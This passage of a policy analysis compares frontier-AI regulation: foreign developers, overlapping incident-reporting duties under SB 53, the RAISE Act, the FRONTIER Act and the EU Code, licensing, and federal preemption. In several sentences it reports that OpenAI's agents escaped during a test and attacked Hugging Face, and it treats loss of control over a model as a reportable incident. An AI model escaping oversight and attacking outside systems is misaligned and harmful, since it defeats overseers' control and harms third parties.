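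| Duties on hosts and distributors | App stores and resellers can drop the service; F's own website remains available unless the government blocks it | Cloud companies can refuse to run the model; others can still run it privately |
| Recognition of the home regulator | Helps if that regulator inspects F for the same risks | Helps only if that regulator reviewed the decision to publish |

### Burdens at home and leverage abroad

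Opponents of strict licensing can argue that it would burden A while F sold to the same customers without inspections, audits or delays. Price differences would add to A's disadvantage. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Customers who already have a much cheaper alternative may leave if regulation delays the American model or raises its price.

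This criticism of the current American proposals is fair, because F's model is below their thresholds. The federal government's voluntary review has a similar gap, since it does not so far cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Congress could keep licensing and fix much of this by applying the rules to any company that sells a sufficiently capable model in the United States, wherever the company trained it.

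DeepSeek's concessions in South Korea suggest that governments have leverage over hosted services. A foreign company that wants to sell in a large market has a reason to accept that market's rules, and may then follow them everywhere because running two versions is expensive. Slaughter and May ask whether the EU act will have such a "Brussels effect." The act could also drive companies away, and a small country that demanded full inspections would probably lose the service. Product testing requires less of F than opening its laboratory, so F is more likely to stay and comply.

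The critics are mostly right about downloadable weights. F earns nothing from a free download, so a government has little to withhold except the business of local hosts. A total ban would also have drawbacks for safety. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. American frontier models had been unavailable to its responders.

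Rules for A alone would still have some benefit. If open models trail by about half a year, restricting M's hacking abilities gives software companies that long to find and fix the flaws M can exploit. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. They benefit only if they use that time, and they would have less of it if the lag shrank.

A license could also help preserve the lag. F may have made some of its progress by stealing A's methods or training on M's answers. Better security at A and closer monitoring of its customers would make both harder. Nobody has measured how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress depends on these practices, so legislators should not count on a large effect.

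A country can't use access to its market as leverage over a model that F never exports. F could use the model internally for a year, and F's agents could escape during a test and break into a company on another continent, as OpenAI's did. F would have sold nothing there, so regulators there would have had no license to revoke and no model to review. Only F's own government could have inspected the laboratory beforehand.

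## Duplicated and conflicting duties when both kinds of rule apply

Several governments can regulate developer A at once, unlike foreign laboratory F, which few can regulate. A has offices in California and New York, sells M in Europe and would fall under any federal law. Each of these governments has written or proposed duties for both the company and its models. Complaints about "overlap" cover at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

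### What can go wrong

The mildest problem is filing the same evidence more than once. The California Legislature requires covered firms to send summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires them to send the same summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The FRONTIER Act would add a copy for the Under Secretary of Commerce. On the default schedule of every three months, A would make twelve submissions a year with much the same content. The two state duties match because Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations on RAISE with a text nearly identical to SB 53, though legislators then won back some stronger measures, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

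Developers have a harder time complying when laws define the same term differently. In California and New York, a "large frontier developer" has annual revenue above $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it is one that over three years has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would be large only under the federal bill. A company with $900 million in annual revenue that spent $300 million a year on AI would be large only under the state laws.

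The definitions of a "critical safety incident" differ even more. Under RAISE, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition that the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives omits. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack would probably have counted as a loss of control under the federal bill but not under RAISE.

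One law can also undermine another. Suppose A gives a new model confidentially to a few power companies so that they can fix flaws before hackers learn what the model can do. The federal FRONTIER Act's exception for confidential deployments would let A postpone its public report, but New York's RAISE Act requires A to publish a report by the day it deploys the model. A could redact anything that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but publishing a report at all would reveal that the model exists. A can obey both laws by publishing, but this would defeat the purpose of the federal exception.

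The duties would strictly contradict each other only if A were ordered to keep the model secret. RAISE allows redactions needed to comply with federal law, which should resolve most such conflicts between New York and federal requirements. But an American secrecy order might not excuse A from a reporting duty in Europe.

Finally, one authority may treat another's clearance as proof that a company acted properly. The FRONTIER Act does this for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which injured people could sue only for willful misconduct. A court could not find willful misconduct if the IVO had followed its obligations under the Act and the Under Secretary's rules, even if those rules were poor. ARI and Anthropic both reject this approach for developers. Under either proposal, complying with federal law would give a developer no immunity from liability under state law and no presumption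 against it.

### Who must hear about stolen weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, A's security staff find good evidence that someone has copied M's weights, but nobody has been hurt. A has signed the EU Code of Practice. Assume that SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all apply, although the last two are not yet in force.

Under the FRONTIER Act, A would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The 72 hours start when A knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so A could not gain time by delaying a formal finding. State attorneys general who had opted in would also receive the report. The EU Code sets its deadlines by severity, as CSIS notes, and gives A five days, until Saturday, to tell the AI Office about stolen weights.

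California and New York would get no incident report, because both states count a theft of weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Three weeks later, at noon on a Monday, A learns that hackers used the stolen copy to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died. A must report to New York's office within 72 hours, by noon on Thursday. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so its report is due on the Tuesday two weeks later. A might argue that the attack, not the theft, caused the death, in which case neither report would be due. A might also never learn which model the hackers used.

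If other hospitals are in imminent danger, all three American laws require A to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One call could probably satisfy all three. But in both states this faster deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. The theft of a model doesn't become one until somebody has been hurt, so the 24-hour rule can't help the first victim.

| Rule | Report if nobody has been hurt | Report after a death or injury | If there is an imminent risk to life |
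|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Appropriate authority, 24 hours, but only after the first injury |
| RAISE Act | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Appropriate authority, 24 hours, but only after the first injury |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, five days | Already due | The five-day deadline has already started |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary, 72 hours | Already due; A can amend it | Law enforcement, 24 hours, even before anyone is hurt |

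A developer could meet all the ordinary deadlines by sending a report to every authority within 72 hours. The report would often be incomplete, but RAISE and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer amend it. The differing definitions matter much more, because an authority may not hear of the theft at all if its rule's definition doesn't cover it.

If A were in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, the theft could also start a separate exchange with its IVO. If the IVO decided it could no longer stand by an earlier finding that A's safeguards were adequate, it would have seven days to tell A and the Under Secretary. A would then have seven days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to judge it. A would have to send the Under Secretary both documents within 21 days of receiving the IVO's report. The Under Secretary could also order a special assessment. This would repeat some of the incident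 report but add an outsider's view of why the theft happened.

### A licensed company with a refused model

No law yet combines a discretionary firm license with model approval, so suppose that Congress enacts both. Firm A's license is in good standing, and its staff have been using model M since March. In June the regulator refuses to approve M because the model can help design a pathogen. A wants to know whether its staff can keep using M.

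If M needs approval only for release, A may keep using M internally after the refusal, under the conditions of its license. Hundreds of A's employees would then go on using a model that the government had found too dangerous for the public. If M needs approval for every use, the employees must stop, and A would be unable to run M to find out why it helps with pathogens or to test a repair.

A better statute would make the regulator list the acts that a refusal forbids, and make the refusal override the license for those acts. Similarly, a pilot may fly only with a valid license and in an aircraft with a valid certificate. The regulator could ban ordinary internal use of M but let a small team study it in isolation. The licensing authority should also be told about the refusal at once, because it may reveal a wider problem. The refusal is a reason to doubt A if M is dangerous because A skipped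 its tests, but not if M is dangerous because biology is hard to filter out of training data.

The FRONTIER Act shows how to write such an order. Its emergency orders could restrict internal use by particular people or for particular purposes. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover any model that A developed afterwards and trained largely on M's outputs. This would include A's small October model if A distilled it from M after receiving the order, however little compute the training took. Without such a rule, A could transfer a refused model's abilities to a new model with a different name.

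The same bill could make a later licensing law harder to use. Its emergency procedure would be exclusive, so another law could authorize federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly referred to the section containing that procedure. If Congress later created a licensing agency and omitted the reference, the agency might be unable to stop A's internal use of M in an emergency.

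### Accepting one report for several laws

RAISE already has a limited way to reduce duplicate filings. New York's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to New York's, or stricter. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following the designated federal rules. SB 53 has a matching provision.

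The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify in both states, because their deadline is at least as short as the states' own and they cover thefts that cause no harm. The EU Code would not qualify, because only federal rules count. The RAISE provision also covers only incident reports, so A would still have to file its quarterly summaries of internal risks. Neither state has to designate any federal rules.

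A federal rule can qualify as equivalent under RAISE even if it does not require developers to report to New York, so the state might not receive reports directly. The FRONTIER Act would give attorneys general reports on request, but RAISE puts a specialist office in charge, and that office might have to rely on the attorney general to pass them on.

Letting A file one form that goes to every authority entitled to the information at the same time would avoid this. The required contents are already similar. RAISE requires the date, a short description, the reasons the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use, and the FRONTIER Act requires nearly the same. California may already share incident reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and New York may pass its reports to other government bodies. The form would have to use the broadest definition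 of an incident and the shortest deadline, or some authority would receive too little information or receive it too late. It would also have to be sent securely, since a report on how thieves copied M's weights would help others do the same.

A legislature could also choose a lead authority. The FRONTIER Act does this for lawsuits over its reporting rules. A state attorney general who had opted in could sue a developer, but would normally have to notify the federal government first. If the U.S. Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. This would protect the developer from defending two suits over one missed deadline, but it would also let a reluctant federal government take over a state's strong case and settle it cheaply.

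### Five versions of preemption

Federal preemption removes duplication by displacing state law, and the proposals differ greatly in how much they would displace.

The broadest preemption proposal is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while states could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. The draft's own transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

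The line between development and deployment doesn't suit the incidents of 2026, many of which happened during testing or internal use. Under the House draft, states would lose power over much of that activity and keep it mainly over released models. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws." ARI's president, Brad Carson, replied that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

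The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the subjects but dropped the time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill doesn't define "new", which could mean duties that states create after the bill becomes law or any duty that goes beyond federal law. SB 53 would survive under the first reading, but much of it would not under the second. The blocked subjects also include any certification, registration or "other approval" for developing or releasing a model, so a state probably could not license frontier developers or approve their models.

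Trahan's November rewrite would displace only state laws that are less strict, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. ARI's proposal would not directly displace any state law, but a firm's compliance with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Anthropic would allow no preemption until Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, federal law would replace state law only for functions that Congress expressly took over, such as testing covered models.

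| Proposal | What happens to state law | RAISE's duty to report stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws on model development are blocked for three years | Unclear for a model like M that is both in service and still in development |
| July FRONTIER Act | No "new substantive obligations" on three subjects | Blocked, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| November rewrite | Only weaker laws are blocked | Probably blocked if the federal rule keeps its 72-hour deadline and covers thefts that hurt nobody |
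| ARI | State duties remain, but an equally protective federal duty satisfies them | A federal report satisfies it if the federal rule is at least as protective |
| Anthropic | Blocked only for chosen functions, after Congress passes a strong federal law | Remains unless that law takes over incident reporting |

A rule that displaces only weaker laws is hard to apply when two laws are each stricter in a different respect. Anthropic's proposed federal rule would cover every theft of a covered model's weights but allow 15 days for the report. New York's RAISE Act covers only thefts that cause death or injury but requires a report within 72 hours. If Congress adopted Anthropic's rule and a court compared the laws as wholes, the court might discard New York's shorter deadline because the federal definition was broader. ARI's approach of comparing one duty at a time is safer because it would preserve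 that deadline. Under that approach, a federal report on the tenth day after the hospital death would not excuse A from having missed New York's deadline.

The administration has also tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, as CSIS describes, and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast. A threatened lawsuit may be worse for a company than either a state law or its repeal, because the company must keep complying without knowing whether the law will last.

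### What duplication costs

Nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with both SB 53 and RAISE, because RAISE is not in force. Any figure for that cost, or for the cost of complying with the FRONTIER Act, would be a forecast. Amodei's estimate that 95 percent of the effort goes into minor requirements is a chief executive's impression and does not measure any of these laws.

As a rough estimate, suppose each quarterly summary took 80 hours of specialists' time at $250 an hour, and A wrote all twelve from scratch. The total would be $240,000 a year, less than 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a company of that size could easily pay it. RAISE also accepts information that a developer has already published in a system card, so the developer doesn't have to write a separate report on the model.

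During an emergency, the burden of duplicate reporting is probably better measured in engineers' time than in money. The few engineers who understand how a thief got into A's systems are best able to draft the reports and answer regulators' questions, and they can't do that while they are fixing the vulnerability. This is a good argument for a single incident form but a much weaker one for abolishing state laws, since most of the benefit would come from coordinating the paperwork.

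### When overlap is useful

ARI would deliberately create some overlap by eventually having two examiners check each developer's compliance in each area of risk. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, so a lenient verifier could expect to be noticed. A verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

This works only if the two examiners gather their own evidence. If A leaves a dangerous test result out of its quarterly summary, three government offices reading that summary will all miss it. A second laboratory that ran its own tests on M might find the danger. Somebody also has to compare the findings and be able to act on them.

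Overlap is also valuable when one authority is unwilling to act. State enforcement powers are most useful when the federal regulator is short of staff or too close to the industry. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep enforcing such laws if they don't single out AI developers, so it might not block a similar suit.

Overlapping powers to block a model are harder to justify. Suppose two authorities each wrongly block 5 percent of safe models, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can block a model, about 9.75 percent of safe models will be blocked, nearly twice as many as with one authority. The extra wrongful blocks may be justified for the few models that could cause mass casualties. For most others, it would be better to let several authorities test the model and require them to send their findings to one regulator, which would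 decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons.
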